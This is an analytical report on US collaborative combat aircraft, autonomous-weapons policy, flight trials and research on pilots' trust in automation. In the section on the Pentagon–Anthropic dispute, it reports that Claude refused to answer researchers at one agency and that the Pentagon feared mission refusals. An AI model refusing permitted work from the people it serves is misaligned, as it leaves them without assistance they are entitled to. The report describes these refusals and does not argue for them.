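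Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode are exempt from the directive's reviews. So are some weapons that operators supervise, such as those defending a deployed uncrewed aircraft against attack, if they target equipment and not people. A CCA that shot down a missile heading for it might qualify. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

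The Air Force describes its CCAs as semi-autonomous, so an operator must select their targets, either individually or as a specific group. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a type of aircraft does not. If a pilot tells a CCA to attack four J-20s that both of them are tracking, the CCA may choose when to fire and which to fire at first, and it remains semi-autonomous. If the pilot tells it to attack any J-20 it finds in the next half hour, it becomes an autonomous weapon and needs the senior reviews.

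A weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get further input from the operator. Jamming may block that input, in which case the weapon has to stop.

The directive uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" rather than trust, but several of its rules would help crews calibrate their trust. The controls must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system each perform. The services must certify that operators have the right training, and must help them understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. If engineers change the software after operational testing, further tests must confirm that critical safety features still work, which matters for an aircraft that can change its mission software in flight.

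The directive includes no measure of whether crews have calibrated trust. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how strictly it applies the rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### The 2026 push for speed

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He ranked the risks of moving slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". He also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services and to waive internal requirements that slow adoption, unless the law imposes them.

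In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, described a new chapter that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it. The doctrine says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. This warning concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

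The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and sets four standards for military AI. "Reliability" means performing as required under given conditions, while "robustness" means maintaining performance outside the intended ones. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's behaviour toward given objectives, and "controllability" is the ability to monitor it and take corrective action. Near Taiwan, pilots would care most about robustness, because Chinese forces would try to create conditions that the designers had not expected.

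A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a rushed revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment over the use of force. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The 90-day deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 rules may have changed.

Pentagon spokespeople have promised more than the directive requires. One told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement describes current practice, which a later defense secretary could change without breaking any rule.

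### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The year's biggest public dispute over autonomous weapons was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's demand for broad access does not show that it planned to put Claude in such a weapon.

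On 3 March the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its contracts through designations under two separate laws. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers interference by "any person", not just an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so the judges did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November.

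The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found this worry reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved such refusals.

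Anthropic and the Pentagon were both arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared a model that attacks when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared one that won't act when ordered. A pilot has to worry about both. The presidential memorandum addresses the Pentagon's concern directly by requiring that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It addresses Anthropic's concern through its general requirement for reliable, controllable systems.

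The dispute has no known direct connection to CCAs, whose mission software comes from a pool of six other companies. But the restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work, so they could affect which tools those companies use to write that software.

### Declarations and UN talks

Governments have also written international texts about military AI, none of them binding. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for training personnel to understand an AI system's limits and avoid automation bias. No international text comes closer to the idea of calibrated trust. Each summit in a separate series on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) has produced a new statement.

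| Text | Backers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Australia, Japan and South Korea | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain and South Korea | United States, China |

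By 2026 the United States and China, whose aircraft matter most in this competition, had both declined to endorse the latest text. Few commitments have been lost, since the earlier documents contained principles but no inspections, but the two governments now have no current statement that both accept.

Binding rules would most likely come through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. A group of government experts did most of the work in the first half of the 2020s. Before the review conference of November 2026, the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

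Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, which has more experience of recent drone warfare than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Instead of starting negotiations, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

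In a UN General Assembly committee in October, a larger group of 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, as the Red Cross noted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The General Assembly votes by majority, so opponents cannot block its resolutions, but they are free to ignore them.

A treaty on weapons that select their own targets would probably not cover a CCA whose pilot picks the targets. It could cover a CCA's autonomous mode and the drones in the outer layer of Taiwan's proposed Hellscape. Its scope would depend largely on how it defined such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on a definition. China has supported a ban in principle, but a paper it submitted in 2022 counted weapons as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop them once they had started. Few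 air forces would want to buy such an aircraft. So for at least the next two years, the main limits on CCAs will be those that countries set for themselves.

### Numbers, pilots and jamming

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, saying, "Today we need both quality and quantity," according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027.

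The first step of the argument is the strongest, but it does not show what to buy in quantity. A long-range anti-ship missile costs roughly $3 million, so the price of one CCA would buy eight to ten. The missile does not require the same trust between pilot and machine, though someone has to find its target. A CCA can search, return and fly again, which may justify its higher price if enough of them survive. This comparison matters more to the sixth step than anything about crews, and the public wargames have not settled it.

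The US Air Force was about 1,800 pilots short in 2024, including more than 1,100 fighter pilots, and RAND estimated in 2019 that training one F-35A pilot cost about $10 million. If the Air Force bought 1,000 crewed fighters instead of 1,000 CCAs, at a typical 1.25 pilots per aircraft, it would need 1,250 more pilots and about $12.5 billion to train them. It could pay experienced pilots more to stay, which would help with the existing shortage but not with crewing another 1,000 fighters.

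A CCA still needs people to maintain it, load its missiles and direct it in flight. Two operators flew the GJ-11 strike that Chinese television showed in November. The saving in personnel is largest when one pilot directs several aircraft, which also leaves that pilot the least time to check what each one is doing.

Supporters of the third step tend to overlook a problem with communications links. If the links to a CCA are good enough for a pilot to approve a shot, they may also be good enough for the pilot to direct the aircraft fairly closely. If they are too poor for the pilot to approve a shot, a semi-autonomous CCA can fire only at targets its pilot has already selected, though it can still carry sensors, jam radars or draw fire.

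One reply is that a link too poor for steering can still carry a brief approval. Another is that the pilot can assign a particular enemy flight before the link drops. Both replies are sound, but the second works only for targets that someone has already found. Against a surprise attack in heavy jamming, the aircraft would either have to use an autonomous mode, which needs senior approval under the 2023 rules, or hold its fire.

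### Whether trust follows reliability

Engineers could object that the fifth step overstates the importance of trust. If the software works, crews will learn to rely on it, and if it doesn't, training won't help. On this view, the money should go to better software.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose half of all missions take place in heavy jamming. Without a CCA, the crew succeeds in 60 per cent of missions, jammed or not. The software succeeds in 90 per cent of unjammed missions, and its success rate in jamming varies across the table.

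| How the crew uses the software | 40% success in jamming | 60% success in jamming | 80% success in jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Only where it does better than the crew | 75% | 75% | 85% |

In the first column, calibrated trust does 10 percentage points better than blind trust. Once the software is as good as the crew under jamming, blind trust does as well as calibrated trust, so the engineers are right about overtrust. But the loss from distrust grows from 15 points to 25 as the software improves. A government that spent everything on software and gave its crews no reason to use it would gain nothing.

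Heather Roff and David Danks, who have written on trust in autonomous weapons, distinguish between expecting something to behave predictably and trusting someone because one understands their values and reasons. Pilots trust each other in both ways. Software gives them grounds only for expecting predictable behavior, and the word "teaming" is risky if it leads crews to trust software in the second way too.

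A harder problem for the argument is that calibration requires knowing how reliable the aircraft is in the situation at hand. Nobody will know how a CCA performs against Chinese jamming until China uses its wartime equipment, which it has strong reason to keep hidden. Crews could therefore enter a war in the Taiwan Strait with trust calibrated for the Nevada desert. The best available reply is that software can warn a crew when conditions differ from those in its tests. This would be valuable because the pilot would know to be cautious, but would still not know the aircraft's success rate.

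### Speed of fielding

Hegseth's view that slowness is the greater risk leads to a different objection, that forces should field aircraft first and let trust develop through use. His September order on defences against drones applies this approach. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order does not cover CCAs. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

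The case for fielding CCAs quickly is stronger than its critics usually allow, because crews can't learn how far to trust an aircraft they have never flown with. A squadron with six imperfect CCAs this year may learn more than one that waits three years for good ones. But early use mostly teaches crews about common faults. To be 95 per cent confident that a dangerous fault occurs in fewer than one sortie in 300, testers need about 900 consecutive sorties without it. Twelve aircraft each flying three times a week would take 25 weeks to complete them, and a major software update could force testers to restart much of the count. Simulation can shorten this, but only for faults it can reproduce.

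Under the last principle of the counter-drone order, a delivered system counts as a success only when operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. This is close to the fifth step of the argument, even though the order was written to speed things up.

### Whether human control slows one side

If China lets its aircraft fire without approval and the United States does not, Chinese aircraft might shoot first. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments at the February 2026 summit faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted restrictions but feared being the only ones bound by them.

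The size of the handicap depends on the distance between the aircraft and the number of shots to approve. Two jets flying toward each other, each at 900 kilometres an hour, close 500 metres every second. If a pilot takes ten seconds to approve a shot, they close 5 kilometres, which matters little when they start 100 kilometres apart but is half the distance when they start 10 kilometres apart. If one pilot had to approve 20 shots one at a time, it would take 200 seconds, long enough for the jets to close the full 100 kilometres. Human approval is therefore practical for a pilot with two CCAs at long range, but much less so for swarms or close combat.

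Pilots could reduce the delay by approving an attack on a whole enemy flight at once, as the directive permits. There is also little public sign that China has given up human control of its drones. Operators on the ground still direct the GJ-11, and PLA writers share many of the Americans' doubts about whether commanders can trust AI. Outsiders might not notice if Chinese practice changed, but that is a stronger reason to design CCAs so that the Pentagon could change their settings later than to change those settings now.

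### Trust as a sales word

"Trusted" is also a marketing term. ExecutiveGov's article on the counter-drone order includes an invitation to book seats at an industry summit, where "trusted AI and autonomy" is a topic alongside directed energy and quantum computing. Manufacturers can call almost any product trusted because buyers have no agreed test of whether a product can be trusted. Officials can also use the word to reassure the public that a person remains in charge, without specifying which decisions that person makes.

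Supporters can reply that advertisers also use words like "safe" and "reliable", and that this doesn't make safety unimportant. The better question is whether trust affects what a buyer does. The Air Force plans to withhold part of the software fee until operators are satisfied, which ties some of the vendors' pay to trust. But satisfied operators may like the software too much, and the fee gives vendors a reason to make it seem dependable as well as be dependable.

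The claim about deterrence has a similar weakness. A CCA deters China only through what Chinese commanders believe about it, and they can count aircraft far more easily than they can judge whether American pilots rely on them correctly, although exercises might show them some of this. Calibrated trust could still determine how well the aircraft fight if deterrence fails. A buyer who took that seriously would publish the level of reliability, or of misplaced reliance, at which it would refuse delivery. The Air Force has announced no such level for the CCA.

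## Flight trials

A buyer could measure that kind of reliability in flight trials. Most trials so far have only tested whether one step works at all, while engineers keep everything else easy. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* gives the example of a laser test in which engineers load the target's path into the tracking system beforehand, so they can check the laser's focus without worrying about its aim. Outsiders therefore need to know what the testers made easy, but announcements often leave that out.

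### Software against pilots

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, held a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s against each other, with guns as the only weapon. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five rounds.

The conditions suited the software, which always had its opponent's exact position, something no real sensor provides. It also often fired head-on at very close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because real aircraft could collide. The contest left out missiles, radar and jamming. Five rounds is also a small sample, since software that won only 55 per cent of such fights would still win five in a row about one time in 20. Shield AI, whose software has since flown the YFQ-44A, bought Heron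 in 2021.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose controls can imitate those of other aircraft. Engineers can change its control software between flights. The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ* that AI software flew the X-62A 12 times in December 2022 and in a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in 2023. During 21 test flights, the X-62A came within about 600 metres of the other aircraft at a combined speed of roughly 1,900 kilometres an hour.

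A test pilot sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the software at any moment. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. Nobody fired a weapon, and the software probably received the F-16's position over a data link, since the Air Force was still adding sensors to the X-62A in 2026. A CCA has no pilot aboard, so if its software fails, other software or a remote operator connected by radio has to detect the problem.

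In 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the front seat while the X-62A fought a simulated threat. Hatch and Kozaitis, writing for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reported that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The flight was good evidence that Kendall trusted the safeguards, but it added little to what was known about the software.

The tests of April 2026 were an advance because the software had to work from a sensor. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*, describes how the software used live data from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A to intercept another aircraft in flight. The pod tracks heat, so the X-62A could do this without switching on a radar that an enemy might detect. The target was a crewed T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports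 27 intercepts in eight flights, while the Air Force said only that there were several, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed Martin makes the pod and wrote the software. The company's figure doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether the T-38's pilot tried to get away.

### The CCA prototypes

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. According to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), the companies test their own aircraft, the Air Force independently evaluates them at Edwards in California, and its Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada works out how a squadron would use them.

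In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that mission software from other companies was flying on both designs through A-GRA, Collins's on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* relays General Atomics' account of a Collins flight. Someone switched on the autonomy from a ground console, and an operator sent the aircraft mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. Anduril's switch from Shield AI's software to its own, also reported in Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*, was a harder test of the interface because the second program had to take over an aircraft already in the air.

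These flights showed that the interface carries the right messages. They provided much less evidence about the quality of the software, because a program can carry out every command and still use poor tactics. The pairings of software and aircraft were also planned, and the aircraft's maker was on hand to help. If the Air Force wants to be able to change suppliers quickly, it should test one company's software on the other airframe at short notice.

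On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airfield in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, and General Atomics paused its flights. The company reported in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published on 21 May, that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses those figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If they are wrong, it can pitch the nose too far up or down, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to recover. General Atomics corrected the software and held a review with the Air Force before resuming flights.

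The crash was caused by a fault in flight autonomy, which is supposed to be the easier of the two layers. An aircraft's weight and balance also change on every combat sortie as it burns fuel and fires missiles. Prototypes are built to find such faults, and a six-week pause is short. However, the public explanation comes from the aircraft's manufacturer.

Weapons testing had started by then. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) dates its start to February. Before the live shot, the YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could see how it handled, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. They then checked the data link between aircraft and missile, and whether, in simulated conditions, the aircraft carried out an operator's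 commands exactly.

The YFQ-42A's shot in November was also at a "digital target" (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such a shot can show that the missile separates cleanly, lights its motor and responds to guidance, but not that the CCA would have found a real aircraft or that the missile would have hit it. The YFQ-42A's missile did have to drop from an internal bay, which the YFQ-44A doesn't have. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, argues that the bay could be a large advantage, since missiles hung under the wings make an aircraft easier to see on radar.

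In its account of the YFQ-44A's shot, the U.S. Air Force said that only a human can decide to release a weapon, and that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". General Dale White said in the same account that such tests confirm that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the pilot gives the order to fire and the software carries out the rest of the sequence. But the operator cannot maintain command and control "at all times" if an enemy jams the link.

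The Experimental Operations Unit has spent much of its time on ground operations. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* describes an April exercise at Edwards that tested the logistics of keeping a CCA flying. In July the unit serviced, refuelled, loaded and relaunched YFQ-44As at Creech, in Nevada, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The time between landing and relaunch limits how many sorties a small fleet can fly.

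### The Ghost Bat's missile test

Australia's MQ-28 had already hit a real target. On 8 December 2025 it shot down a drone over the Woomera range, the day before ministers announced money for more of the aircraft. Boeing (2025) gave the fullest account of the sequence:

1. The MQ-28, an E-7A radar aircraft and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from different places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28, with responsibility for safety and for overseeing the attack.
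3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target. All three aircraft shared the targeting data.
4. The MQ-28 moved into position, and the E-7A gave it permission to fire.
5. The MQ-28 fired one AIM-120, which destroyed the target.

The government confirmed the outcome but not each aircraft's role. In the ministers' announcement, the Australian Department of Defence described the MQ-28 as a wingman to both crewed aircraft, without saying which of them found the target or gave permission. Three days later, the department (2025) mentioned only the E-7A. It also identified the target, which Boeing had called "fighter-class", as a Phoenix Jet, an Australian-made target drone. Boeing claimed the first air-to-air kill by an autonomous aircraft using an AIM-120, while the department called it "one of the first" by a CCA. Both claims can be true, because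 Turkey's Kızılelma drone had shot down a target shortly before with a different radar-guided missile.

Boeing's own account also doesn't support its claim of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". A crewed fighter found the target, and a person on another crewed aircraft approved the shot. The MQ-28's software flew the aircraft into position and fired, which is useful and close to what the US Air Force wants from its CCAs. But the three aircraft needed working links with each other. If jamming had cut those links, the MQ-28 would have had neither a target nor permission to attack one.

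### Valiant Shield 2026

In June 2026 an MQ-28 flew from Rota in the US-led Valiant Shield exercise. According to Newdick (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Debuts In Large-Force Combat Exercise In The Pacific*, the other participants were Australia, Japan, Canada and New Zealand. Americans ran the MQ-28 detachment, and Australian aviators came as observers.

Before the exercise, the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield* said CCAs would fly defensive and offensive missions against other aircraft. Tran's later account, *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, mentions "multiple" sorties over 11 days but doesn't describe the missions. Boeing's release, reprinted by Joint Forces News as *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026* (2026), lists eight types of crewed aircraft that took part alongside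 the MQ-28. One is the EA-18G, the US Navy's jamming aircraft, but Boeing didn't say whether it jammed anything the MQ-28 relied on.

Pacific Air Forces published photographs of the MQ-28 beside an F-15EX fighter and presented the flight as a demonstration of human-machine teaming. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, noted that it was unclear whether the fighter's crew had controlled the drone. The photographs may show only two aircraft flying in formation.

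The lessons officials described were mostly about support. The Experimental Operations Unit wanted to know what it takes to keep a CCA flying from a remote airfield. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, whose squadron supplied the base, told Tran that the ground control unit depends on generators, the generators depend on fuel, and the operators can't plan without communications. An uncrewed aircraft on a small island still needs many people and machines there, and a Chinese missile could hit those too. Major Daniel Pesich of the experimental unit said it would build on the exercise, aiming to integrate faster each time. Tran mentions "both successes and failures" without giving an example of either.

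### The conditions of each trial

| Trial | Who controlled what | Links jammed? | Did the target resist? | Runs | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Software flew one simulated F-16, a pilot the other | No links to jam | Yes | 5 rounds against the pilot | DARPA |
| X-62A against an F-16, 2023 | Software flew, with a safety pilot aboard | Not stated | Yes, a crewed fighter | 21 flights; number of dogfights not stated | DARPA, US Air Force |
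| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Software flew, with a safety pilot aboard | Not stated | Not stated | 27 intercepts | Lockheed Martin; the Air Force gave no number |
| Collins software on the YFQ-42A, early 2026 | Operator sent mission-level commands | Not stated | No target | 1 flight described | General Atomics |
| Software switch on the YFQ-44A, February 2026 | Two mission programs in turn | Not stated | No target | 1 flight | Anduril |
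| MQ-28 missile test, December 2025 | Super Hornet tracked, E-7A authorised, MQ-28 fired | Not stated | Not stated | 1 shot | Boeing; the government confirmed the hit |
| MQ-28 at Valiant Shield, June 2026 | Operators on the ground; any control by fighter crews unclear | Not stated | Not stated | "Multiple" sorties | US Air Force, Boeing |
| YFQ-44A missile test, mid-2026 | Human ordered release, aircraft fired | Not stated | No physical target | 1 shot | U.S. Air Force |
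| F-22 directing a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Pilot gave broad orders, software carried them out | Not stated | Simulated tasks only | 1 flight described | US Air Force |
| YFQ-42A missile test, November 2026 | Human ordered release, aircraft fired | Not stated | No physical target | 1 shot | US Air Force |

The blank entries for jamming are hard to interpret. Testers may have jammed some of these links without disclosing it, since the results would be useful to Chinese engineers. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the aircraft can cope with jamming.

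### Steps not yet shown

In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said in September that it would be the first time CCAs went through the whole chain of an attack live. He expected the exercise to answer simple questions, such as whether the radio and the "target" button work properly, and to begin building trust. The Air Force had ordered the aircraft into production three months before he spoke.

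The trip to Florida is about 2,870 kilometres, slightly more than the distance from Guam to Taipei. The prototypes can't refuel in flight, so if they made the trip without a stop, a CCA could reach Taiwan from Guam but not return. Tankers won't solve that until the Air Force equips the aircraft to refuel from them.

No trial in the table combined a live missile with an opponent known to be fighting back. Testers can't fire at a crewed jet, but the Air Force flies QF-16s, old fighters converted into full-size target drones, from the same Florida base where the CCAs landed. If a CCA found a manoeuvring QF-16 with its own sensors, under jamming, and shot it down on a pilot's order, that would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far.

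The Air Force has also yet to show one fighter pilot directing two CCAs in a fight, although its early plans paired two with each advanced fighter. The F-22 pilot in October directed one. Operators aboard an E-7A have controlled two live MQ-28s and a simulated third, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. They sit at consoles while someone else flies the aircraft, whereas a fighter pilot has to fly and direct the CCAs at the same time.

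The lack of repeated trials is the cheapest of these gaps to close. If the X-62A attempted 27 intercepts and all succeeded, its true success rate under those conditions is very probably above 89 per cent. A single successful shot is much weaker evidence, because a system that works only one time in four would still succeed on its first attempt 25 per cent of the time. The same applies to the GJ-21's one reported landing aboard the *Sichuan*.

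Independent testing has only started. Staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which doesn't report to the CCA programme office, collected data at Creech in July. Some of that work may need repeating, because the Air Force won't choose its main supplier of mission software until summer 2027, and crews may then fly with software that none of these trials used.

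## Experiments and surveys on trust in machines

Pilots act on how reliable an aircraft seems, which can differ from the reliability established in tests. Psychologists have studied this difference for decades, mostly with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. Experiments with military cadets, senior officers and fighter pilots are fewer and more recent.

### Trust matched to reliability

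The standard account of trust in machines is *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. They argue that trust guides how much people rely on a machine when it is too complicated to understand fully.

Misuse means relying on a machine beyond its limits. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its officers kept following a navigation system that had failed more than a day earlier. Disuse means rejecting a machine that works, as operators at some paper mills did with automated controllers. A crew directing collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) could make either mistake, by firing at everything the software marks as hostile or by keeping a reliable aircraft out of the fight.

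Automation bias, a kind of misuse, can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

Lee and See wanted trust to change as much as the machine's reliability does, a property they called resolution. The software in the earlier example succeeds in 90 per cent of missions without jamming and 40 per cent with it, so if a pilot's trust barely drops when the jamming starts, that trust has poor resolution. Lee and See also wanted specificity, so that a pilot could trust an aircraft's navigation without trusting its target identification.

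*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as the sign of calibrated trust. This helps experimenters because errors are easier to observe than an attitude.

### One detector in different skies

How much a crew should rely on a system depends on where they use it. Suppose a system flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks (objects that sensors are following) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. In an area where 100 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, it would flag 95 hostile tracks and 198 others, so only 95 of its 293 flags, or 32 per cent, would be right.

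The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 98 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 tracks correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

| Hostile tracks among 10,000 | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Unflagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 209 | 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 293 | 32% | About 1 in 1,900 |
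| 1,000 | 1,130 | 84% | About 1 in 180 |
| 5,000 | 4,850 | 98% | About 1 in 21 |

In a sky full of airliners, a crew should doubt every flag and can mostly ignore unflagged tracks. Early in an invasion, the flags are nearly always right, but an unflagged track is much more likely to be an enemy. A crew with habits suited to peacetime would then doubt correct flags and trust unflagged tracks too much. The hardest case is a crisis that may be turning into a war, because the crew doesn't know which row of the table applies. At these error rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong once about 2 per cent of tracks are hostile.

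Checking with a second system helps. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, both would flag about 90 of the 100 hostile tracks and only about four that were not hostile. But a decoy that fools one sensor may well fool the other, and jamming would change the error rates.

A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Crews may therefore be worse at catching a system's mistakes when it rarely makes them.

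### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with parts of each hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The study described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

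Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

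These results are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem. A changed answer is an error only if the advice was wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. But the researchers made the advice wrong in half of the conditions, regardless of how they had described the adviser's testing, so a participant could reasonably follow the advice and still get the wrong answer.

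Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier civilians who were 25 or younger and had some university education.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Effect of saying the adviser was well tested | Almost none | Switched nearly twice as often |
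| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | +27 points | −7 points |

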